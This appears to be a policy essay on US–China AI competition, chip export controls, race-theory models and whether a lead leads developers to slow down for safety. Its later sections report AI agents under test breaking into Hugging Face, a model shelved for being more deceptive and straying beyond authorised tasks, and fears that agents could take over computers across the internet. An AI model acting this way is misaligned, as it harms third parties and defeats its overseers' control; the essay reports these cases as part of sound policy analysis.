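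Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It depends on high stakes, because a leader with little to lose has no reason to share. If the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4, the leader refuses to share, whatever the size of the gap.

A very wide gap can also prevent a race, but only when ordinary AI discoveries are worth little. In that case, a laggard with no hope of winning gives up or accepts a deal. When ordinary discoveries are worth more, the laggard keeps doing research for their sake, however far behind it is. If they are worth too much, no pact works, whatever the size of the gap. AI already has large commercial and military uses, so it seems unlikely that China would stop its research just because it expected to lose the race to transformative AI.

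The leader can sometimes pay the laggard with money instead, but this can fail where sharing knowledge works. If the leader offers only money, the gap keeps growing until the leader no longer fears the laggard and stops paying. A laggard that foresees this refuses the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, so the leader still has a reason to keep its promise.

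The historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without nuclear weapons, some of them able to build a bomb within a decade, objected to giving up that option without getting anything in return. The final 1968 version promised them access to civilian nuclear technology.

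This example is better evidence for the idea of a bargain than for the exact gap. The historian Dane Swango denies that the United States meant the treaty as a trade of technology for restraint, and some studies find that civilian nuclear help makes countries more likely to seek weapons. Stafford and Trager answer that the promise of technology was still essential to getting other countries to sign.

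### The case against racing at all

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is against a country's own interest even if it would probably win. They grant the racers' main assumptions, including that AGI may come soon and could give whoever controls it the power to dominate everyone else.

Their first argument is that a race makes several disasters more likely. Well-behaved AI would prevent only one of them, a takeover by systems with goals of their own. It would not stop a rival from starting a preventive war, for instance, or a small group from using AI to seize power. Society needs time to prepare for such dangers, and a race takes that time away.

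A race also weakens safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI systems for safety work before the next one replaces it. Tests that detect danger are also of little use to a developer that would lose too much by stopping. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, racing would slow the threshold as well as speed up the frontier.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question how much winning the race is worth. A small lead may not be enough to dominate a rival, and a large one is hard to keep because rivals can steal or distil models and sabotage data centres.

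They put the argument into a payoff table. At first, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and restraint alone 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race although both would prefer mutual restraint. To account for the extra risks and the doubtful prize, they lower the mutual race to 1 and racing alone to 3, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

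Under the revised payoffs, a country unsure of its rival would still do at least as well by racing. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint are both worth 3. If the rival races, racing is worth 1 and restraint 0. The conclusion therefore depends on the further claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race, while agreements, inspections and penalties make it less likely to.

They also say that a country that races has two priorities, slowing its competitors and avoiding anything that slows its own development. By that description, denying China chips would be part of racing if the main purpose was to reach AGI first. It is harder to classify if the purpose is to let both countries go slower, which is how Amodei defends it.

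### What chip denial does to restraint

Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same top speed. In a short extension, which they did not publish, chip denial lowers the follower's top speed to v. A leader waiting on the threshold then has to wait longer, and the follower's eventual restraint is worth less to the leader. The lower cut-off rises from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α − β(v − g).

In the example, if denial cuts the follower's top speed by a quarter, the lower cut-off rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the largest lead at which the leader would wait at a hazard of 0.9 falls from 0.29 to 0.09. If denial makes the follower no faster than safety research, the follower never catches up. The two cut-offs then meet at 1, and the leader waits only when the danger alone is reason enough.

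In this extension, denial never makes the leader more willing to wait, and in the middle region it can remove the reason to wait. This result assumes that the leader always sees what its rival does and can respond in time. If it can't, it needs a margin over its rival, and Anthropic's argument becomes somewhat stronger.

The United States could tighten chip controls now, or it could threaten to tighten them unless China agrees to a joint pause. Roussel and colleagues treat the lead as fixed in their moratorium model, but their formulas can still be used to compare these two options. Suppose that C is 3, W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the American lead is 0.2, and that tighter controls would widen the lead to 0.3. The table gives China's average payoff in each case, assuming the United States pauses.

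| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The lead stays at 0.2 | 0.119 | 0.151 |
| The lead widens to 0.3 | 0.047 | 0.073 |

China races if the lead is 0.2 whatever it does, and also if the United States tightens its controls in advance. But if the controls tighten only when China races, China's payoff is 0.119 from pausing and 0.073 from racing, so it pauses. The risk of catastrophe is 2.7% when the United States imposes these controls outright and zero when it only threatens them.

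The United States also does better with the joint pause, which gives it an average payoff of 0.88, compared with 0.74 if it widens the lead and China races. Once China had paused, the United States would be tempted to widen the lead, because it would get 0.95 if China kept pausing. But China would then do better by racing, which would leave the United States worse off than under the joint pause. The US promise not to widen the lead is therefore credible only if China can see that the controls have tightened and can still respond.

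In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib recommend a threat of this kind. They argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal.

Their first point is a problem for the example above, where a joint pause at a lead of 0.2 leaves China with only a 12% chance of winning. China might reject that pause, whatever the payoffs in the table, unless the deal also let it catch up. The deal could include American chips. Stafford and Trager count not imposing export controls as one way for a leader to share technology.

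Anthropic would widen the lead before negotiating because it expects talks to go better with a larger lead. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows American technology policy towards China, gives another reason in *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026). It argues that if advanced AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can risk slowing down only if chip controls slow China down as well.

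In the moratorium model, Anthropic's expectation is right if China fears catastrophe enough. A lead of 0.3 produces a joint pause without bargaining at C = 5, but makes China refuse at C = 3. Similarly, in the pact model, a wider gap makes the laggard more willing to sign, as Anthropic expects, but beyond some point it can make the leader unwilling to offer anything. Nobody knows where China's C lies. If it is low or moderate, the case for the threat is stronger, because the threat can work where a large lead alone would not.

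A threat also has to be conditional, so China must believe that the controls will tighten if it refuses and will not if it agrees. American policy since 2022 has given it little reason to believe either. When President Trump allowed H200 sales in December 2025, he seemed to get nothing in return, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). He had already won a trade truce at his October meeting with Xi without offering chips.

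The offer may not be worth much to China either, and threatening to withhold chips that China is already refusing has little force. The Carnegie Endowment notes that China's drive to make its own chips began long before the American restrictions, and that the government had already signalled it would make customers keep using Huawei's products. In November, hundreds of thousands of H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval, which fits that account.

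Computing power as a whole is a stronger bargaining tool than one chip, because it includes smuggled chips and rented data centres. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the gap between American and Chinese compute in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud providers, the gap would fall from a peak of 7 times in 2027 to between 3 and 5 times by 2030. The difference between these scenarios roughly shows how much compute Washington could threaten to take away or offer to provide. That difference would shrink if China's own chip production grew quickly, so the threat may be stronger now than in a few years.

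Even a good bargain works only if China keeps it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* rates China's willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety as low, and recommends combining limited talks with maximum pressure. That rating matters as much for Anthropic's plan as for Goldstein and Salib's, since both end in talks.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that mutual restraint benefits both countries, but that an agreement holds only while each has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. Between two equally capable countries, it therefore holds only if a cheater would need a long lead to gain a decisive advantage. A country that begins the agreement well ahead already has part of that lead, so its rival has less time to react. The wide lead that Anthropic wants to bring to the talks could therefore make China more reluctant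 to rely on any resulting agreement.

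## How far chip denial widens the lead

Supporters and critics of chip denial often mean different things by the American lead. Some measure it in compute, and recent estimates give the United States six to nine times as much as China. Others measure it in months, and recent estimates range from two to eight. Race models use Δ, a difference in capability that nobody has measured.

### Counting chips

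The ninefold figure comes from Parrack (2026), *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an October analysis for the research group Forethought. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a slightly smaller lead, roughly 7 to 1. Using customs records and data on domestic production, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

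Figures for Chinese production are far more lopsided. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI also estimates less than 4% for 2026, and thinks the share could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. These percentages compare only one year's output from two companies, and China's total stock is much larger than they suggest because it includes years of legal and illegal chip imports. The percentages are a better guide to where the ratio would head if the controls stopped all imports.

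Counting chips by location also misses rented compute. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on the capacity of Nvidia's H100 chip. Companies have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide since 2022. If Chinese companies rented 2 million of them, all in the United States, counting by user would change Epoch AI's split from 72% to 10% into 62% to 20%, an American lead of about 3 to 1. Cloud providers do not publish the true figure, which may be much lower or higher than 2 million.

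### Counting months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high on a common index. On December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier.

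The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4. By this method, it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so an estimate depends partly on when it is made. The method also compares open models with closed ones rather than China with the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Chinese companies may have stronger closed models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

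The lag is longer in some skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, the Chinese GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two earlier Chinese models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, the better one matched closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer such tests. In April, the American evaluators at CAISI put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind across a wider set of benchmarks.

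Months are also an awkward measure of a capability lead because the pace of progress changes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. If it doubled every 2.75 months instead, the same ratio would correspond to a lag of 2.2 months, even though open models would be no closer in capability.

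### Did the gap shrink because of the controls?

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, Graylin argues that denying compute has not preserved the American lead. By his account, the gap between the best American and Chinese models was once 12 to 14 months and shrank to two or three while Washington tightened the controls. He thinks denial has pushed Chinese companies to use compute more efficiently and develop their own chips.

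He does not explain how anyone measured either gap. Other evidence also suggests that the gap has narrowed, but by less. On Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. AISI found that the lag in hacking ability was six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in its latest tests. This evidence counts against a forecast by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the capability gap would widen as the controls increasingly hindered China (CNAS, 2025).

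A shrinking gap does not show that the controls failed. Chinese developers might have caught up sooner, or overtaken American ones, if they could have bought every chip they wanted. The controls also take time to work, because developers can keep using the chips they already have. And Washington loosened some controls during part of this period, including those on the H20 and H200 chips.

### Why so much compute buys so few months

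A large national lead in compute translates into a much smaller lead for any one developer. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) notes that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their best models. A country with less compute can still train one excellent model, but it has less left for experiments, competing developers and serving customers. Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. It estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the rest to serve users.

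Parrack estimates that a national lead of 9 to 1 gives a leading American lab about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. The American lab could run more experiments at once, but many would have to wait for the results of others, so its research might be about 1.9 times as fast. On these numbers, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute.

Chinese developers can also learn from American models by distillation, without matching the research behind them. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and says they also use American models to speed up their own research. Graylin replies that nearly all developers distil one another's models, and that a country producing more than 40% of the world's AI papers hardly depends on copying. Both can be true, since distillation could explain why Chinese models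 follow American ones so closely, and Chinese research could explain why they need relatively little compute to do so.

Published methods help developers in each country catch up with the other's techniques. Chinese developers usually describe their new techniques in detail when they release a model, according to Graylin, so American developers can use them too. Anthropic argues that better methods multiply the value of compute but cannot replace it.

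Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the estimated number of dealers in China by the chips each one sold. Their medians are about 530,000 and 700,000, and the combined range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%.

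Trade data are a separate sign of smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

These estimates give a rough idea of what better enforcement could achieve. If a Chinese lab lost a third of its compute, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, its research would slow by a little under a fifth, and it would lose about two months of progress over a year. That would be a large addition to a three-month lag, although the lab could make up some of it by renting chips or distilling more. Ending distillation might matter more than ending smuggling, but nobody has a comparable estimate of its effect.

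### Whether compute will count for more

Supporters of denial expect the lead in compute to matter more in the future. Until recently, the supply of skilled researchers limited how much a developer could do with extra chips. As AI systems take over more of the research, a developer can use extra chips to run more of them. Anthropic expects this to make a compute advantage compound.

On Parrack's estimate, an American lab doing research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart would extend its lead by nearly six months of its own progress every year, if nothing leaked. If AI removed some of the bottlenecks and research speed rose with compute to the power of 0.8 instead of about 0.5, the same 3.5-fold compute advantage would make research 2.7 times as fast, and the lead would grow by more than seven months a year.

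The recent record does not show anything like this, since open-weight Chinese models have kept up or moved closer. Either leaks are cancelling the advantage or compute does not yet speed up research as much as Parrack assumes. Parrack accepts that a lead is "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight by distilling models or stealing their weights, and wants slower development partly to give American labs time to improve their security.

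Chinese labs could also pool their compute. If three of equal size combined, an American lab with 3.5 times the compute of each would have less than 1.2 times as much as the joint project. The national ratio would still be 9 to 1, which in Parrack's analysis would let the United States run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces, even if its models were no better. That would make the country more powerful without necessarily giving the leading lab more room for safety.

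### What racers do with dearer compute

The models described earlier take each racer's capability as given, so chip denial has to be added as an outside change to it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) instead has each racer buy compute at some price and split it between performance and safety. Chip denial can then be represented as a higher price for one racer.

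Let Xp be the compute a racer spends on performance and Xs the compute it spends on safety. Its performance and safety are

p = B × Xp^β and s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ).

The exponents β and α measure how quickly performance and safety grow with compute, while B and A measure how productive the racer is at each. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as the system becomes more powerful. A racer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its safety, s, is the odds that it avoids a disaster, so s = 9 means 9-to-1 odds, or a 90% chance. In the main version, any racer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster reduces every racer's payoff by d, and each racer also pays for its compute.

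If a racer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, four times as much compute halves the odds of avoiding disaster, so a 90% chance falls to 82%. When θ is 0.5, the odds rise by about 41%, and the same 90% chance rises to 93%. Unless a racer also shifts its spending towards safety, more compute makes it safer only when θ is below α/β.

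When the racers are identical and all pay the same price for compute, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price raises safety if and only if θ > α/β. Under that condition, performance grows faster than safety as everyone buys more compute, so a higher price slows performance more than it slows safety. They think a strong trade-off between performance and safety is probably more likely, but they have little evidence about θ.

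Chip denial raises the price for only one side. The table illustrates the difference using solutions to the paper's equations for two otherwise identical racers, with α = β = 0.5, A = 10, and B, d and the starting price all equal to 1. This example does not come from the paper. The two columns have different starting points because θ also affects how hard safety is overall.

| Whose compute price doubles | Risk of disaster if θ = 0.5 | Risk of disaster if θ = 2 |
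|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 26.9% | 7.4% |
| One racer's | 28.0% | 6.8% |
| Both racers' | 29.3% | 6.4% |

Doubling one racer's price has roughly half the effect on the risk of disaster as doubling both, and in the same direction. When θ is 0.5, the denied racer has less to spend on safety and becomes more dangerous, which outweighs the other racer's small improvement. When θ is 2, both become a little safer. In both cases, the other racer's chance of winning rises from 50% to between 57% and 59%. At these values, denial does more to decide who wins than to prevent a disaster.

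Jensen and colleagues find a different effect when the price difference is very large. If one racer's compute becomes cheap enough while its rival's price stays the same, the chance of a safe outcome approaches certainty, because the favoured racer can win easily and put its remaining resources into safety. This is the closest the model comes to Amodei's argument, but the result depends on one racer getting almost free compute. Denying chips to China would make American compute cheaper only to the extent that those chips went to American developers instead.

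A small discount on compute for one racer makes the outcome less safe, unless θ is low, and only a large discount makes it safer. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, Jensen writes that safety can be especially bad when one racer is only slightly ahead, because the racer behind may then trade safety for performance to catch up.

The paper also considers racers who differ in how well they turn compute into performance. When θ is high, subsidising the more productive racer improves safety more than giving the same subsidy to its rival. When θ is low, subsidising the weaker racer is better in the main version of the model, because a wider gap pushes that racer to cut corners. If American developers are more productive, a high θ therefore favours denial and a low θ counts against it.

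Jensen and colleagues find that, at many parameter values, subsidising the racer who fears disaster less is safer than subsidising the more careful one. The less fearful racer was under more pressure to cut corners, and the careful one will cut few in response to the subsidy. The clearest exception is a rival that believes safety takes almost no effort, at least when only the winner can cause a disaster. Anthropic's evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions supports chip denial if they do so because they hold that belief. If they simply feel more pressure to catch up, denial could make them even less careful.

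The model assumes that racers choose once, cannot leave the race and value performance only for its effect on who wins, which limits how far its results apply to chip controls. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer for many chosen parameter values but did not prove them in general.

A price is also an imperfect stand-in for an export control. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the main threat from a bottleneck in the AI supply chain is losing an input altogether, since higher prices for most upstream inputs barely change the final cost. The price comparison fits smuggled chips quite well, because they can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. But if a developer cannot get enough chips at any price, denial caps the number it can use.

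### What would measure the effect

Chip denial has clearly restricted Chinese developers' compute. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese labs have named compute as a main constraint on their progress and blamed export controls for the shortage. No one knows how many months this has added to the American lead, because that depends on where Chinese developers would be without the controls.

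Amazon can buy any chip Nvidia sells, yet its Ergo model was 177 days behind the best closed model in December, nearly twice as far as Kimi, which was 93 days behind. Much of a lag can come from talent, strategy or a late start, so it would be wrong to attribute all of Kimi's lag to chip denial.

A better comparison would follow Chinese labs that are exposed to the controls to different degrees. Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. The November rule on rented compute threatens that supply from February 2027, while labs that rely on chips inside China should be less affected. If the labs that lose rented compute fall further behind over the following year and the others do not, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much denial widens the lead, measured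 in time.

To measure how far chip denial widens the lead, researchers would need to know how much compute each lab had before and after, which the labs do not publish. They would also have to test every model on the same tasks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single set of tests gives a poor picture over several years. A one-year comparison would largely avoid that problem, but stockpiled chips or heavier distillation could still hide the effect. Converting the result into a race model's Δ would also require measuring how much sooner a developer could release its models if it dropped its precautions.

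## Whether leaders spend a lead on safety

If chip denial widens the American lead, American developers still have to choose to use it for safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader always does. Economists who study ordinary commercial races often expect instead that the leader will work harder than its rival.

### What patent-race theory predicts

In a patent race, firms spend money on research and the first to finish gets the patent. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models races in which luck affects progress and each firm reacts to the other's position. In its main model, the leader puts in more effort than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap narrows. The same holds in a second model under certain conditions.

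A small example, not from the paper, shows why. Two firms compete in stages for a prize worth 1. In each stage, a firm's chance of moving forward one step is its share of their total spending. If each firm needs one more step to win, each spends 0.25, wins half the time and gains 0.25 on average after its spending.

When the leader needs one step and the laggard needs two, the leader gets the prize if it wins the stage. If it loses, the firms are level, which is worth 0.25 to each. The leader therefore has 0.75 at stake, while the laggard has only 0.25 because winning would draw it level.

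| Steps the laggard needs (the leader needs one) | Leader's spending on the next stage | Laggard's spending | Leader's chance of winning the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.0007 | 95% |

The leader outspends the laggard whenever there is a gap, so it never drops below its rival's pace. But it spends much less when the gap is wide than when it is narrow. This fits Amodei's view that two countries that are nearly tied will both keep pushing ahead.

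The leader relaxes only because the laggard has almost given up. A Chinese developer that kept working hard for other reasons, such as AI's commercial uses, would give an American leader less room to relax. Spending is also different from carelessness, since a firm can spend heavily on safety. Spending more closely matches the speed of capability work, which pacing would reduce.

### Leaders in the laboratory

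Zizzo (2002) tested the multi-stage version of Harris and Vickers's model in an experiment, *Racing with uncertainty*, and found only limited support for it. Tied players invested more near the end of the race, but that may have been part of a general tendency to invest more as they progressed, which Zizzo could not explain. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind. The race also did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened, unlike in the last row of the table.

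A newer experiment, reported in Kassab and Xie's *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), matched the theory more closely. It paired players randomly and anonymously in races with no fixed end and complete information, and varied who started ahead and how far the players were from the target. Average effort was highest among tied players, lower among leaders and lowest among followers, as in the table. Players also invested more after a round in which knowledge had spilled over between them. If distillation has a similar effect, it could speed up the race as well as narrow the gap.

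How hard a laggard tries also depends on the type of prize. Klein and Schmutzler's *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests* (2021) compared a series of small prizes with one large prize awarded partly on past performance. With repeated prizes, laggards tried harder than leaders who had made the same effort in the first period, but with a single prize, being behind intimidated them. A laggard is therefore more likely to give up in a race with one decisive prize than in the continuing contest that Anthropic expects.

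None of these experiments let players choose how safe to be. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, which did, players who were ahead chose unsafe development less often, but that result was statistically fragile. The behaviour of AI developers is more informative, although there are few of them and they rarely reveal all the reasons for their decisions.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI took a week to find out, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. It delayed certain larger training runs for future versions of its next flagship model, Astra, until August 28.

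OpenAI also slowed Astra itself. In early August it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in the model and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month it announced a pause in some model work, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were good enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A spokesperson told Fortune that these measures had delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks".

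A more costly decision followed in late September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

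These decisions do not fit s = Δ/e well. Under the formula, a developer without a lead takes no precautions. OpenAI was behind Anthropic before Astra and only caught up afterwards, yet it slowed down while Anthropic was saying publicly that it would not.

Before the release, OpenAI may have thought Astra was further ahead than it was. That could explain the August delays, but not the September decision, which OpenAI made after Artificial Analysis reported the tie.

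OpenAI had a lead of a few months over the best Chinese models, and its delays were shorter than that lead. The lead may have made the delays easier to accept, but the reasons OpenAI gave for them were an incident, a dangerous capability and failed tests. In a passage quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had agreed on shared standards. His argument would apply equally to a developer with no lead.

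OpenAI also gave up fairly little by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. It could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. It was preparing to go public, and another incident like the one at Hugging Face could have harmed it far more than a few weeks' delay. OpenAI had also introduced alignment tests that could block a model before its own staff used it. A company that has committed to such tests may stop a model whatever its position in the race.

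OpenAI's conduct is therefore better evidence that danger and commercial risk restrain developers than that a lead does. A firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model also slows down unilaterally when the hazard is high enough. If danger and commercial risk were what restrained OpenAI, it would probably have made the same choices with a smaller lead over China, though perhaps not if a Chinese model had been about to overtake it.

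### Amodei's limit on slowing down

On September 12, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over computers across the internet.

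He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal about the dangers from current models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

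Amodei argues that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, according to passages quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). If they slowed more, he argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were avoiding, and perhaps become able to dominate democracies militarily. A larger lead therefore permits a longer slowdown, which is why he also asked Washington to act against chip sales, smuggling, rented compute and unauthorised distillation.

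If both countries' labs would advance equally fast at full speed, and only the American labs slow down, the time they gain for safety work before the Chinese labs catch up equals their lead, however they spread the slowdown. Suppose the lead is four months and the American labs slow to half speed. The Chinese labs catch up after eight months, when the American labs have made four months' worth of progress and so gained four months for safety work. At three-quarters speed, the lead would last 16 months, but the American labs would still gain only four.

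An extra year or two for safety work would therefore require a lead of 12 to 24 months, the lead Anthropic hopes for by 2028. Recent estimates of the actual lead are two to eight months. Amodei thinks pacing can give developers time without sacrificing the American lead, but by these figures that is possible only if the lead grows while American developers slow down, or if China slows down too.

### What the other labs agreed to

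*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed publicly, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the call. Support had been building since July, when Amodei, several of his co-founders and some senior OpenAI staff signed an open letter asking for ways to pace AI development (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

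These endorsements are weak evidence about whether a lead produces caution. The labs were in different positions, and one that is behind has an obvious reason to welcome limits on the leader. Endorsing was also easy, because no lab had to slow down until the others did. ABC News noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that putting the agreement into practice would be harder. In November, Amodei set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

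Anthropic does not appear to have changed its position because its lead grew. In July it asked for tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). In August it saw no need to slow down. Amodei's essay appeared three days after Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI had drawn level. This sequence fits his explanation, that the danger had grown, better than it fits the buffer theory.

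Anthropic's proposed policy nevertheless depends on a lead. Under Amodei's rule, American companies with no lead over China should not slow down unless China does too. Outside evaluators would still make sense without a lead, but they mainly check a developer's precautions. It is hard to tell whether Anthropic has slowed its own work. It released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, within three months of the essay, but Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast. Outsiders also do not know how quickly the company would otherwise have moved.

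### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

Parrack thinks the United States can slow down by more than its lead in months suggests. He takes the safety case for pacing as given and asks how much it would weaken national security. By pacing he means running research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the compute labs use for it, while they continue to deploy AI. He thinks the main American advantage is a lead of several years in compute, and that slower research would not reduce it.

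He also suggests that pacing might barely slow a lab's progress. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A lab that avoided such setbacks by pacing itself might progress as fast as one that rushed. This may be true of OpenAI in 2026, but if it were generally true, labs would have a selfish reason to slow down and would need neither an agreement nor a lead over China to do so.

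The argument from compute is stronger. With the 3.5-fold compute advantage that Parrack estimates, a leading American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with about 29% of its own compute. Using 57% would give it twice the Chinese lab's research compute and make it about 1.4 times as fast. It could put the other 43% into safety and security and still extend its lead by about three and a half months of its own progress a year, compared with nearly six at full speed.

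These figures assume nothing leaks. American labs have not pulled away even while they were presumably trying to go fast, so one that slowed down could lose ground. But if Chinese labs advance partly by distilling American models, slower American progress would give them less to copy, and the lead would shrink more slowly than in the four-month example.

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when American labs could not. Pooling would remove most of a single American lab's advantage and leave it little to spare for pacing. Part of the answer in his broader argument is that the United States would keep its nine-to-one national advantage for running AI systems. If China put half its compute into research and one American lab matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for deployment as China, or 15 times as much if three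 American labs each matched it.

Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States was slowing down. If the national compute ratio fell from 9 to 3 and the ratio between labs fell in proportion, the American lab's research would be only about 1.1 times as fast, leaving almost no room for pacing. Parrack's case for slowing down therefore relies on chip denial as much as Amodei's does, but to preserve a compute ratio rather than to add months to the lead.

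The United States might also lose its lead by accident. Its larger quantity of AI would again be a fallback, since it could field several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. That would help most if the two sides' models were about equally good. It would reduce the military danger more than the safety one, because if China pulled ahead, its developers would decide how carefully to build the most capable systems.

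### The critics' case

Critics doubt that American companies would use a larger lead to be careful. In *2028*, Anthropic describes the task as largely to "avoid squandering our advantage", which treats the lead as something to keep. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote in a post that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (quoted in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). If he is right, the companies were speeding up while they led China.

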